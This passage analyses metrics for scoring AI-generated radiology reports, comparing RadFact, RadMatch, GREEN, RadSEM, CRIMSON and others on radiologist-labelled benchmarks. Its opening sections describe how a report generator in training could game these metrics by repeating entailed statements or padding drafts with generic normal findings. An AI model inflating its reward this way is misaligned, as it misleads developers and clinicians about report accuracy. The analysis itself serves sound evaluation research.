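*RadMatch* tests this weakness on 200 reports from ReXVal, a collection of report pairs in which radiologists counted the errors. Repeating each report in full raised its GREEN score by an average of 0.08, although the second copy added no information. RadMatch's error count changed by only 0.02, because its matching step links a repeated finding to the same reference finding. Adding five generic normal statements raised RadMatch's error count by 0.08 and lowered the GREEN score by 0.06. Adding three hedged abnormal statements raised the error count by 2.33 and lowered the GREEN score by 0.32.

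The duplicated reports also show why a metric's agreement with radiologists is not enough to make it a suitable reward. GREEN's rank correlation with the radiologists' error counts was 0.62 before duplication and 0.63 after. Duplication padded every report in the same way, so their ranking barely changed. In training, however, a generator can pad some reports and not others, and can vary what it repeats.

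Repeating only the entailed statements can also raise RadFact's precision. Suppose a draft has three entailed statements and one false one, for a precision of 75%. Repeating the whole draft gives 6/8, which is still 75%, but repeating only the three entailed statements gives 6/7, or 86%. Recall stays the same because the draft conveys nothing new. RadFact's six splitting rules do not require GPT-4 to remove duplicates, although it might do so anyway. A developer training on RadFact could delete repeated statements before scoring, but a generator could still add different normal statements that most reference reports contain. Scoring abnormal findings separately would at least show whether the gain came from these normal statements.

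## Partly correct statements and clinical importance

RadFact's judge either accepts a statement or rejects it, so the score does not show how wrong a rejected statement is or how much the error matters. Suppose the reference report contains "small right pneumothorax, smaller than before" and the draft contains "small right pneumothorax, unchanged". The draft is wrong only about the change, but neither statement entails the other, so the mistake lowers both precision and recall. An invented pneumothorax also lowers both if the reference rules one out, but it lowers only precision if the reference doesn't mention pneumothorax at all. The partly correct statement therefore lowers the scores at least as much as an invented one.

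The draft would score better if it contained less, since deleting "unchanged" would restore precision, though not recall.

Clinical importance doesn't affect the score either. A draft that misses a pneumothorax, which can be an emergency, loses as much recall as one that misses a bony spur on the spine, which is usually just a sign of age.

Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that RadFact penalises "partial errors" and ignores differences in clinical significance, because it relies on strict entailment and does not distinguish between kinds of error. In their example, a draft reports a pneumothorax but not its improvement, and this omission lowers only recall.

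The MAIRA-2 paper avoids fixed error types because a fixed list cannot cover everything a report might contain, whereas an entailment judge can check any sentence. For example, reports in all of MAIRA-2's training collections sometimes mention the side-view image, and CheXprompt, which counts errors of set types, would not detect an invented mention of it. This is a good argument against a closed list, but a metric could still sort errors into types if it had a category for everything else.

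A yes-or-no judge can also miss a serious error. Mall's *Fluent but wrong* describes a lumbar spine report in which replacing "lytic" (bone destroyed) with "sclerotic" (bone abnormally dense) left RadFact's precision and recall at 100%. The altered statement should fail strict entailment, so the error came from the judge, whose worked examples concern chest X-rays. Mall works for Harrison.ai, which is developing its own evaluation framework, and gives only this one example.

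### Naming the error

In GREEN, a language model reads both reports, counts the clinically significant errors in six categories and describes each one. According to *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model can identify false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severity. An effusion on the wrong side can therefore count as one location error. *RadMatch* criticises GREEN because the error descriptions are free text and aren't linked to particular sentences, which makes the count hard to check.

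*ReportQA* (2026) separates a finding from its attributes by asking questions. Radiologists helped draw up trees of findings and their attributes, which a language model uses to turn free-text reports into structured records. Templates turn these records into questions, and a judge answers them using only the report under evaluation. The score is the share of correct answers. If one question asks whether there is an effusion and another asks which side it is on, a report that gives the wrong side leads to one correct answer out of two. However, an invented finding lowers the score only if a question asks about it.

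### Matching findings before grading them

RadMatch pairs findings that describe the same abnormality before it looks for differences. A language model receives both lists of findings and matches those about the same organ and abnormality, even if they differ on its side, its size or whether it is present. Matches on the same side take priority. If the reference has an opacity in each lower lobe and the draft has only the left one, the left opacities match and the right one is an omission. The software then checks that the model has accounted for every finding, and repeats the call if it has not.

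The next step compares each matched pair on ten attributes. Fixed rules handle status, side and some comparisons and measurements, and a language model grades the rest. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management and minor if the draft is partly right.

| Attribute | Example of a minor difference | Example of a major difference |
|---|---|---|
| Status | (always major) | Edema / no edema |
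| Laterality | Wrong side for a routine finding | Wrong side for a significant finding |
| Location | Lobe missing for atelectasis | Lobe missing for a mass |
| Extent | Spread of ascites into the pelvis missing | One metastasis / several |
| Grade | Mild / moderate | Trace / large |
| Appearance | Ill-defined / hazy | Cystic / solid |
| Diagnosis | Emphysema / centrilobular emphysema | Bulla / pneumothorax |
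| Certainty | No definite pneumothorax / no pneumothorax | Possible rib fracture / rib fracture |
| Comparison | Stable / improving | Stable / worsening |
| Measurement | Size missing for a 4 mm lung nodule | Size missing for a lung mass |

RadMatch then labels each match correct, partial (only minor differences) or incorrect, and each unmatched finding missing or unsupported. Partial matches do not count as errors. The draft wrongly called the improving pneumothorax unchanged, but this is a partial match because "stable" and "improving" are both reassuring. If the pneumothorax had grown, "unchanged" would be a major difference and would count as one error.

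The attribute grades also show developers what to fix. *RadMatch* found that NV-Reason-CT, a CT report generator, matched 1,852 measured findings in one abdominal collection but gave a size for only 13 of them.

### An effusion on the wrong side

Suppose the reference report contains three statements: "moderate right pleural effusion", "no pneumothorax" and "heart size normal". The draft is identical except that it puts the effusion on the left.

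Under strict entailment, the reference supports two of the three generated statements, because a right effusion does not entail a left one. The draft likewise supports two of the three reference statements, so precision, recall and F1 are all 67%. Scoring counts the draft's one wrong word as two errors, a false left effusion and an omitted right effusion.

RadMatch pairs the two effusions and records one major error because they differ in side. According to its instructions, leaving them unmatched would count a single location mistake twice. The discrepancy count designed for Jev would also be 1, because Jev treats the wrong side as a contradiction. With strictly logical labels, the count would be 2.

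RadMatch avoids the double counting only in its error count. It also calculates precision and recall on significant findings, and reporting the effusion on the wrong side lowers both. If the indication does not make the two normal statements significant, the effusion is the only significant finding in either report, so both are 0%.

Counting fluid reported on the wrong side as one error matches the single edit a radiologist would make, but the mistake can harm the patient in two ways. A doctor might put a needle into the healthy side and leave the fluid on the other side untreated.

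### Forbidding contradictory matches

Unlike RadMatch, Yang and colleagues' metric, RadSEM, never matches two statements that cannot both be true. If the reference contains "moderate pulmonary edema" and the draft contains "no pulmonary edema", RadMatch pairs them and records one status error, whereas RadSEM leaves both unmatched and penalises each. Yang and colleagues worry that a looser method would give the draft partial credit for discussing the right disease. RadMatch gives no such credit, so the practical difference is whether a reversed finding counts as one error or two.

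RadSEM works in three steps. A language model first rewrites the findings sections as single statements, removing comparisons with earlier images and splitting findings in paired organs into left and right. It then matches compatible statements and labels how they differ. Finally, ordinary code calculates the score. Each matched pair receives a weight:

pair weight = (1/3)^k × detail factor

Here k is the number of ways in which one statement is broader than the other, such as "left lung" instead of "left upper lobe". The detail factor is 1 if the details agree, 0.75 if they agree partly and 0.5 if they don't agree at all. If the reference reports an 8 mm nodule in the left upper lobe and the draft reports only a nodule in the left lung, the weight is 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.17. RadFact would give this draft full credit for precision and none for recall.

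RadSEM then calculates an F1 score separately for abnormal and normal statements:

F1 = 2 × matched weight / (2 × matched weight + unmatched statements in both reports)

The final score gives abnormal statements a weight of 0.9 and normal ones 0.1. If only one kind is present, it receives all the weight.

The formula gives 1 whenever every statement has a match, however vague the matches are. RadSEM corrects for this by subtracting up to a quarter, so a draft that names every abnormality only in broad terms still scores at least 0.75 on abnormal findings, which seems generous. If the nodule is the only abnormality, for example, the abnormal F1 is 0.79.

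The rule against contradictions works well on constructed examples. Yang and colleagues rewrote 599 reports once with synonyms and once with antonyms, and RadSEM scored the synonym version higher in 597 cases. They also made progressively worse versions of 2,448 real reports, and RadSEM ranked all five versions in the intended order for 81.9% of them. The researchers set these orderings in advance, so the tests show that RadSEM gives lower scores to deliberately worsened reports, but not that its weights match clinical judgement.

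### Weighing errors by urgency

RadMatch assigns each finding to one of four tiers, which its developers adapted from guidance by the American College of Radiology. In simplified form:

- critical: life-threatening and needing communication within minutes, such as a pneumothorax
- urgent: needing attention within hours or days, such as a large effusion
- notable: needing follow-up, further tests or treatment, such as a small effusion
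- routine: needing no action, such as a spinal spur

When findings match, the error takes the highest tier among them, so wrongly denying pulmonary edema is an urgent error even though the draft's statement sounds routine. RadMatch's main score leaves out routine errors, so missing a spinal spur adds nothing. It counts errors in the other three tiers equally, so missing a pneumothorax and missing a small effusion each add one.

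*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to extract the abnormal findings from both reports and weight each one, taking into account the patient's age and the indication. Urgent findings have a weight of 1, non-urgent findings that would change treatment 0.5, minor findings worth recording 0.25, and expected or harmless findings 0. For example, calcification of the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

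GPT-5.2 then sorts the discrepancies into false findings, missing findings and eight kinds of attribute error. An attribute error carries a penalty of 0.5 if it could change treatment and none otherwise. The draft earns credit for each matched finding, where w is the finding's weight:

credit = w × w / (w + attribute penalties)

score = (total credit − weight of false findings) / weight of all reference findings

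One significant attribute error reduces the credit for an urgent finding from 1 to 0.67. The same error reduces the credit for a less urgent finding with a weight of 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.25. The urgent finding therefore loses more credit (0.33 versus 0.25) but a smaller share of its total (about a third versus half).

A perfect report scores 1. If the reference contains weighted abnormalities, a draft that reports only normal findings scores 0. When false findings outweigh the credit, a second formula keeps the score above −1:

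negative score = −excess / (1 + excess)

Here the excess is the weight of false findings minus the credit. A draft that correctly reports a moderate effusion but adds an invented tension pneumothorax (trapped air pressing on the heart and lungs) has an excess of 0.5 and scores −0.33.

The table shows the results of the four methods on two reference reports, assuming the language models make no mistakes. The first two rows use the reference with the moderate right effusion. The last two use a reference that lists a right tension pneumothorax, a moderate left effusion and spinal spurs.

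| Error in the draft | RadFact F1 | RadSEM | RadMatch significant errors | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion on the wrong side | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Effusion missing | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Spinal spurs missing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pneumothorax missing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.33 |

(The RadSEM figure for the wrong side assumes that left and right effusions stay unmatched. They do not contradict each other, but they are at different sites.)

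RadFact and RadSEM cannot distinguish the missing pneumothorax from the missing spurs, while RadMatch and CRIMSON can. For the effusion, RadFact scores naming the wrong side as worse than an omission, CRIMSON scores it as better, and RadSEM and RadMatch score the two errors the same. CRIMSON's ranking suits a radiologist who will check the image, because a draft that names the wrong side still draws attention to an effusion. The ranking is much less suitable for a doctor who acts on the draft alone.

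Even rules based on clinical guidelines can conflict. Suppose a lung nodule measures 7 mm in the reference and 10 mm in the draft. CRIMSON ignores differences of up to 4 mm in nodules of at least 6 mm, so it grades this error as negligible. RadMatch grades it as major because the two sizes fall on opposite sides of 8 mm, a threshold used in deciding on follow-up.

### How far radiologists accept the finer verdicts

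Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON on 30 constructed cases for which three cardiothoracic radiologists had agreed on the ranking of the candidate reports. CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30 cases and GREEN in 10. GREEN passed all three cases about location errors but none of the three about clinical significance. The developers designed the cases to test the distinctions CRIMSON makes, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They did not test RadFact.

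The audit in *RadMatch* is better evidence because it used the output of real generators. Three radiologists each reviewed 20 studies, 60 in total, and confirmed or corrected each of RadMatch's decisions.

| RadMatch's decision | Confirmed by the radiologists |
|---|---|
| Findings match, or a finding has no match | 98.5% |
| No error | 99.4% |
| Error, whatever its significance | 93.6% |
| Insignificant error | 86.2% |
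| Significant error | 75.0% |
| Minor or major attribute difference | 72.7% |

The radiologists mostly agreed with RadMatch that an error existed but often disagreed about its importance. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch had labelled significant, they kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected four. They also upgraded 10 insignificant errors and added three significant ones that RadMatch had missed. RadMatch overstated significance more often than it understated it, but its count of significant errors was still within one of the corrected count in 53 of the 60 studies.

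These percentages probably overstate how often a radiologist working independently would reach the same verdict, because the reviewers saw RadMatch's decision before giving their own. Only one radiologist reviewed each study, and only 12 of the studies were chest X-rays. In those 12, the radiologists kept 9 of 11 significant-error calls.

Some of the disagreement arises because clinical significance is hard to judge. Another RadMatch test used CT reports into which a language model had inserted errors meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists read each altered report and marked only 29% of the errors they found as significant. The rank correlation between their counts was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant errors. Severity weights therefore depend partly on who judges severity, so a developer who publishes a weighted score should also publish the unweighted error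 count.

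## How well the scores agree with radiologists

If RadFact works, it should rank reports in roughly the same order as radiologists would. To test this, researchers ask radiologists to count the errors in a candidate report by comparing it with a reference report, which is the same kind of comparison the metric makes. The researchers then check whether the metric gives worse scores to candidates with more errors.

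The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau-b, which is based on every possible pair of candidates:

tau-b = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / √(pairs the metric does not tie × pairs the radiologists do not tie)

If there are no ties, a tau-b of 0.57 means that the metric and the radiologists rank about 79% of pairs in the same order. A tau-b of 0.15 means about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. In this section, higher values mean closer agreement.

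### Five collections of radiologists' error counts

The averages in the last two columns come from *RadMatch*, which does not cover RadEvalX.

| Benchmark | Reference reports | Candidates | Errors per candidate | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 50 chest X-ray | 200 real reports on other patients | 1.64 | 1.17 |
| RadEvalX | 100 chest X-ray | 100 drafts from one generator | – | – |
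| RadEvalExpert | 208 chest X-ray | 624 drafts from three generators | 4.67 | 3.94 |
| RadPref | 100 chest X-ray | 200 texts, by a generator or a language model | 2.64 | 1.36 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 100 CT | 300 rewritten references with planted errors | 2.64 | 0.77 |

ReXVal, from 2023, is the oldest of the five. For each reference report, its developers picked one high-scoring report on another patient from MIMIC-CXR for each of four metrics (CheXbert, BERTScore, RadGraph and BLEU). Six radiologists then counted false findings, omitted findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons that the reference doesn't make, and omitted changes since an earlier study. The candidates are therefore well-written human reports about the wrong patient, and their errors may differ from those in generated reports.

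RadEvalX uses drafts that the M2Tr generator wrote for the Indiana University collection. Two radiologists agreed on the counts, which include two extra categories for uncertainty that the draft adds or drops. The generator often produced the same text more than once, and *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* found only 78 different texts among the 100 drafts. RadEvalExpert, which Xu and colleagues released in 2025, has three drafts for each of 148 findings sections and 60 impressions.

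For RadPref, three cardiothoracic radiologists marked errors and rated each candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference). Baharoon and colleagues describe the candidates as a random mix of generated reports, other patients' reports and references edited by a language model. But *RadMatch* notes that every pair in the released data consists of one report generated by MedGemma and one written by GPT. A metric might therefore do better if it is sensitive to which model wrote the text.

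MetricEval-BodyCT, the source of the CT error counts in the previous section, comes from RadMatch's developers and is the only one of the five with CT reports. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each reference three times in the same style, planting zero to seven errors in each candidate. Two radiologists read each candidate without knowing what the model had planted. The planted error counts correlate with the radiologists' total counts at a tau-b of only 0.70, so a metric that found every planted error would still not agree with the radiologists perfectly.

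The candidates also differ greatly in quality. By RadMatch's own measure, the MetricEval-BodyCT candidates convey 90% of the references' critical and urgent findings, compared with 42% for ReXVal and 20% for RadEvalExpert.

### RadFact beside the other metrics

The first six rows of the next table come from *RadMatch*, and the last four from *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*. All RadFact scores are F1. The last column shows how well radiologists agreed with each other.

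| Benchmark and errors counted | RadFact's judge | RadFact | RadMatch | GREEN | CRIMSON | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, total | GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| RadPref, total | GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| RadPref, significant | GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant | GPT-4o-mini | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.23 | – |
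| MetricEval-BodyCT, total | GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant | GPT-4o-mini | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| RadEvalX, total | Qwen, 27B | 0.477 | 0.580 | 0.448 | – | – |
| RadEvalX, significant | Qwen, 27B | 0.398 | 0.491 | 0.347 | – | – |
| RadEvalExpert (200 pairs), total | Qwen, 27B | 0.151 | 0.453 | – | – | – |
| RadEvalExpert (200 pairs), significant | Qwen, 27B | 0.186 | 0.485 | – | – | – |

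RadFact agrees moderately well with radiologists on ReXVal, RadPref and RadEvalX, and poorly on RadEvalExpert. On ReXVal, its 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.68 and includes the values for GREEN and CRIMSON, so the ranking of the three metrics is uncertain. On RadPref's significant errors, all three agree with radiologists about equally well.

RadMatch is ahead of RadFact in every row. The first six rows are weak evidence, because RadMatch's developers ran the comparison and used a different judge, Gemma 4 31B, for their own metric. The last four rows are better evidence, because a separate group ran both metrics with the same Qwen model.

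None of these tests used Llama 3 70B, the judge that Bannur and colleagues chose for RadFact, so RadFact's agreement with radiologists in its original set-up could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

Agreement between radiologists is a useful benchmark, but a metric can exceed it. On the significant errors in MetricEval-BodyCT, RadMatch agrees with each radiologist slightly better (0.45 on average) than the two radiologists agree with each other (0.40). This can happen when the radiologists are inconsistent about which errors count as significant, because a consistent metric can then predict one radiologist's labels better than the other radiologist does. Matching the radiologists' agreement on such a label therefore doesn't show that a metric matches their skill.

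### False findings and omissions separately

A single correlation does not show which errors a metric detects. Schwartz and colleagues used ReXVal to compare only candidate reports for the same image, and ranked them first by false findings and then by omissions. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each metric ranked correctly, excluding pairs it scored equally.

| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both combined |
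|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.7 | 68.7 | 76.9 |
| RadFact | 76.9 | 55.8 | 72.6 |
| GREEN | 71.4 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| BLEU-4 | 42.2 | 49.1 | 45.1 |

RadFact, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, is among the best of these metrics on false findings. On omissions, its 55.8% is not significantly above chance.

This is surprising for a metric that calculates recall specifically to detect omissions. One likely reason is that RadFact's recall also falls when the candidate leaves out a routine normal statement or a detail such as "moderate", which a radiologist may not count as an omission. Another is that the test uses one score per report from each metric. A cautious candidate may contain few false findings but many omissions, and no single score can rank it correctly on both. A more direct test would compare logical precision with false findings and logical recall with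 omissions.

The CT results are quite different. On MetricEval-BodyCT, RadFact's correlation with the number of omissions is only 0.18, though still higher than CRIMSON's 0.11, RadMatch's 0.08 and GREEN's −0.03. Its correlation with false findings is 0.22, far below RadMatch's 0.63 and CRIMSON's 0.44. The dilution described earlier, which is stronger in long CT reports, may explain this weak result.

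The omission figures for CT are uncertain because the candidates had different numbers of omissions in only 33 of the 100 studies. The two tests suggest that RadFact's overall score is a poor guide to omissions, but they do not show that RadFact is generally better at one kind of error.

The mix of errors also varies between benchmarks. Agreement on ReXVal was 0.73 when RadMatch counted only missed or contradicted reference findings, 0.50 when it counted only unsupported claims, and 0.79 when it counted both. On the significant errors in MetricEval-BodyCT, the corresponding figures were 0.21, 0.44 and 0.45. A metric could therefore ignore false findings and still do fairly well on ReXVal, or ignore omissions and still do well on MetricEval-BodyCT.

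### Longer reports contain more errors

On ReXVal, Schwartz and colleagues found a tau-b of 0.546 between report length and the radiologists' error counts. *RadMatch* treats the candidate report's word count as a metric, with more words predicting more errors.

| Benchmark and errors counted | Candidate's word count | RadFact |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, total | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant | 0.24 | 0.23 |
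| RadPref, total | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, total | 0.02 | 0.36 |

On the first two benchmarks, counting words works as well as RadFact, even though a word count cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. Counting words fails on MetricEval-BodyCT because the developers made candidates with few errors similar in length to those with many. RadFact's results on RadPref and MetricEval-BodyCT are therefore better evidence that it detects errors than its higher-profile result on ReXVal.

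A similar baseline in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* counts the total findings in both reports without checking any of them. It scores 0.288 on RadEvalX and 0.261 on all of RadEvalExpert. On the same RadEvalExpert labels, GREEN scores lower, at 0.180, and the one-question version of Jev scores higher, at 0.398.

RadFact's F1 is a proportion, so it does not automatically get worse as a report gets longer. Differences between patients can still inflate its agreement with radiologists. A patient with several tubes and abnormalities tends to have a long reference report that few candidates match well, so the metric's score is low and the radiologists' error count is high. The two then appear to agree, even if the metric scores good and bad reports on that patient about the same.

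Comparing candidates only within the same study removes this effect. Schwartz and colleagues find that BLEU-4 ranks 70.7% of ReXVal pairs correctly when they pool all patients, but only 45.1% when both candidates concern the same image. Every metric they test that uses a reference report gains between 7.1 and 25.6 percentage points from pooling. For RadFact on ReXVal, they find a tau-b of 0.36 within images, while *RadMatch* reports 0.57 across all candidates.

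RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on RadEvalExpert's significant errors also shrinks, from 0.27 across all candidates to 0.10 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.20) within studies. In the 200-pair sample that *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* used, there were 69 pairs of candidates for the same examination. Jev scored 0.246 on the order within these pairs and RadMatch scored 0.043, although RadMatch scored higher across patients. The interval for this difference includes zero, and the statistic gives no credit for ties, which are common with whole-number error counts. Still, the reversal is a reason not to use pooled correlation to choose a metric for comparing draft reports on the same image.

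### Counts, shares and ratings

Most of the benchmark labels are error counts. This puts proportional scores such as F1 at a disadvantage, because a long generated report can contain more errors than a short one and still have higher precision.

*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* measures the effect by calculating both kinds of score from the same verdicts. On the 200 RadEvalExpert pairs, the seven-question version of Jev had a correlation with total errors of 0.320 when the researchers added up the discrepancies and 0.111 when they calculated F1. For the open inference model, the figures were 0.294 and 0.082.

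RadFact scored 0.151 on those pairs. The one-question version of Jev, scored as a count, beat it by 0.171 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.294), but the seven-question version, scored as an F1, came slightly below RadFact. Most of the gap may therefore come from how the software adds up the verdicts rather than from better verdicts. Rescoring RadFact's verdicts as a count would be a simple test of this.

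The penalty varies. On RadEvalX, Jev's count had a correlation of 0.582 and its F1 had 0.561, a difference that could be due to chance. On that dataset's significant errors, F1 had the higher correlation, 0.429 against 0.343.

When radiologists give ratings instead of counts, the advantage can reverse. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared GREEN's usual score, which lies between 0 and 1, with the plain sum of the errors it finds. It tested both on 148 chest X-ray studies from RadEvalExpert and on RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging and in which experts rated each candidate from 0 to 5. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 mini as judge.

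| Radiologists' label | GREEN score | GREEN error count | RadFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error counts (RadEvalExpert) | 0.332 | 0.561 | 0.295 |
| Ratings from 0 to 5 (RaTE-Eval) | 0.420 | 0.197 | 0.312 |

GREEN's error count predicts radiologists' error counts much better than its bounded score does, but the bounded score predicts their ratings much better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same pattern. A rating is an overall impression, and a reader probably forgives two mistakes more easily in a long, mostly correct report than in a short one.

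Baharoon and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction for error counts on ReXVal. Across the dataset's four groups of candidates, GREEN's score correlated with significant errors at 0.62 to 0.70, while its error count correlated at 0.71 to 0.80.

The form of the score does not fully explain RadFact's weakness. RadFact also trails GREEN's bounded score on the RaTE-Eval ratings, where being a share should not put its score at a disadvantage. RaTE-Eval covers 22 body regions, while RadFact's worked examples all concern chest X-rays, so some of the gap may come from using RadFact outside the setting Microsoft designed it for.

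### One question instead of many

The single call described earlier, which asks RadMatch's judge for the number of significant errors without splitting the reports, matched the full procedure on ReXVal and RadEvalExpert. It was close on RadPref's total errors (0.76 against 0.78 for the full procedure) and MetricEval-BodyCT's significant errors (0.42 against 0.45), and clearly better on MetricEval-BodyCT's total errors (0.66 against 0.53).

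A capable language model can rank reports directly, so splitting them into statements is unnecessary if ranking is the only aim. But the single number it gives does not quite measure what the developers asked for.

| Significant errors per candidate | Radiologists | Single call | RadMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 1.17 | 1.69 | 1.17 |
| RadEvalExpert | 3.94 | 3.43 | 2.18 |
| RadPref | 1.36 | 2.29 | 1.40 |
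| MetricEval-BodyCT | 0.77 | 2.40 | 1.15 |

On three of the four benchmarks, the single call's count is closer to the radiologists' total than to their number of significant errors. On MetricEval-BodyCT, its count correlates about as strongly with insignificant errors (0.46) as with significant ones (0.42). RadMatch distinguishes the two much better, with a correlation of 0.17 for insignificant errors and 0.45 for significant ones. RadEvalExpert is the exception. On that benchmark, RadMatch finds little more than half of the significant errors that radiologists count, and the single call comes closer to the radiologists' number.

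RadFact lacks this advantage because it has no categories of significance. Splitting reports into individual statements still provides separate precision and recall scores, and verdicts that a person can check.

### The choice of judge

Bologna and colleagues then developed VERT, a metric in which a language model gives an overall accuracy score as well as GREEN's error counts. With GPT-4.1 mini, VERT's correlation with the radiologists was 0.371 on the RadEvalExpert error counts and 0.447 on the RaTE-Eval ratings, higher than GREEN's bounded score in both cases. The wording of the prompt strongly affected the correlation. When they gave the same model a formula for calculating the score, its correlation on half of the RadEvalExpert candidates was 0.081, compared with 0.369 for VERT.

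Across ten language models tested on RaTE-Eval, VERT's correlation with radiologists' judgments ranged from 0.209 using Qwen3 30B to 0.463 using Claude Opus 4.6, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice between VERT and GREEN.

More reasoning did not reliably improve agreement with radiologists. Using GREEN's instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.449 at its low reasoning setting and 0.200 at its high one. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 0.427 to 0.395. Qwen3 30B improved from 0.041 without reasoning to 0.285 with it. A laboratory that switches to a newer model or a higher reasoning setting should therefore test the judge again.

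RadMatch is much less sensitive than VERT to the choice of judge model. Six models, from the open Qwen3.8-27B to GPT-6 Astra, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 on ReXVal and between 0.51 and 0.53 on RadEvalExpert. Only a small model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, did much worse on RadEvalExpert, at 0.38. RadMatch may be more stable because it gives each call a narrower task and uses fixed rules for part of the grading. However, the VERT tests used different reports, so the comparison is not direct.

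Scores from different judges are not interchangeable, even when they correlate similarly with radiologists' assessments. RadMatch counted an average of 1.62 errors per ReXVal candidate with GPT-4.1 as judge and 1.40 with GPT-5.2. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2 could therefore make a generator appear to produce 14% fewer errors, even if its reports had not changed.

There is less evidence about how sensitive RadFact is to the choice of judge. Bologna and colleagues ran it only with GPT-4.1 mini because they found its software compatible only with OpenAI's models, although the Jev study ran it with a local Qwen model. RadFact's results on RadEvalExpert with different judges (0.151, 0.23 and 0.295) also come from different samples and labels, so the differences between them cannot be attributed to the judge alone.

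Training a judge on radiologists' ratings is another option. Bologna and colleagues trained Qwen3 30B on RaTE-Eval, which raised its correlation with radiologists by up to 25% and made it 37 times faster. However, the trained model returns only a number, so the user loses any explanation of what is wrong with the report.

### Differences in reporting style

Radiologists at different hospitals word the same findings differently, and these differences should not affect a metric's score. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) tested seven metrics on 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 from each of six hospitals in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. For example, the Taiwanese reports contain many abbreviations, and the German ones contain odd phrases from machine translation.

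GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then inserted a few errors into the rewritten version to make a candidate. Banerjee and colleagues scored each candidate against both the original report and the error-free rewrite. Both references should contain the same findings, so a good metric should give the same score both times.

Six of the seven metrics gave significantly better scores at every hospital when the styles matched. They were BLEU-2, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity, RadGraph F1 and two versions of RadCliQ, which combines several other metrics. A generator could therefore seem to do worse at a new hospital just because its reports are written in a different style from the local ones.

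The exception was FineRadScore, in which GPT-4 compares the reports line by line and counts the lines that need correction. Its scores also favoured the matching style at all six hospitals, but the differences were small and not significant. A score can be insensitive to style and still agree poorly with radiologists. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, Bologna and colleagues found correlations of only 0.173 and 0.137 for FineRadScore on their two collections.

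The test probably exaggerates the effect of style, because each candidate is an edited copy of the rewritten reference and shares whole sentences with it. A real generator trained on MIMIC-CXR would share its style but not its exact sentences.

Banerjee and colleagues did not test RadFact. Its judge is also a language model, so it may handle unfamiliar wording about as well as FineRadScore did. But house style also affects which normal findings a hospital reports, and a test that changes only the wording cannot measure the effect of that difference.

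## When the reference report is incomplete or wrong

The radiologists who counted errors for ReXVal compared each candidate with the reference report, as RadFact does. A metric can therefore agree with their counts and still be wrong about the patient, because the radiologist who wrote the reference may have missed or left out a finding, or made a typing error. Someone has to check the images to find out how often this matters.

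### Four possible outcomes for a generated statement

We can classify a generated statement by whether the reference report entails it and whether the image the model received supports it. The examples in the table come from MAIRA-2 drafts that Bannur and colleagues reviewed with radiologists.

| | Image bears it out | Image does not bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as entailed | Small left effusion, which both reports mention | Aorta "unchanged", with no earlier image to compare |
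| Not entailed | Deformity of the breastbone, which the reference omits | Smooth diaphragm, when it is irregular |

Logical precision is the share of statements in the top row, while accuracy is the share in the left column. The top left cell belongs to both, so the difference between the two comes from the other diagonal:

accuracy − logical precision = share true but not entailed − share entailed but not true

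If the two shares on the right are equal, logical precision gives the correct accuracy even though it misclassifies individual statements.

A mistake in the reference can also make a false statement count as entailed. One GR-Bench reference places a slight compression fracture at T1, near the top of the spine. Radiologists who looked at the image located it at L1, below the ribcage, and suspected a typing error. A draft that repeated the error would score higher on both precision and recall than one that correctly reported a fracture at L1.

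The table does not cover findings that both reports miss, because there is no statement to check. One GR-Bench patient has situs inversus, in which the organs are mirrored and the heart lies on the right. Neither the radiologist's report nor MAIRA-2's draft mentions it, and the draft's logical precision is 100%. Bannur and colleagues regard situs inversus as within normal limits. In another case, both reports omit a sideways curvature of the spine that is visible on the frontal image. Logical recall cannot detect either omission, because it only checks for findings in the reference.

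### Invented comparisons with earlier images

The "unchanged" aorta in the table comes from the draft for the patient with situs inversus. MAIRA-2 had no earlier image, and the comparison section stated that there was none. The judge still accepted every statement in the draft. Under strict entailment, it should have accepted "unchanged" only if the reference contained the same claim.

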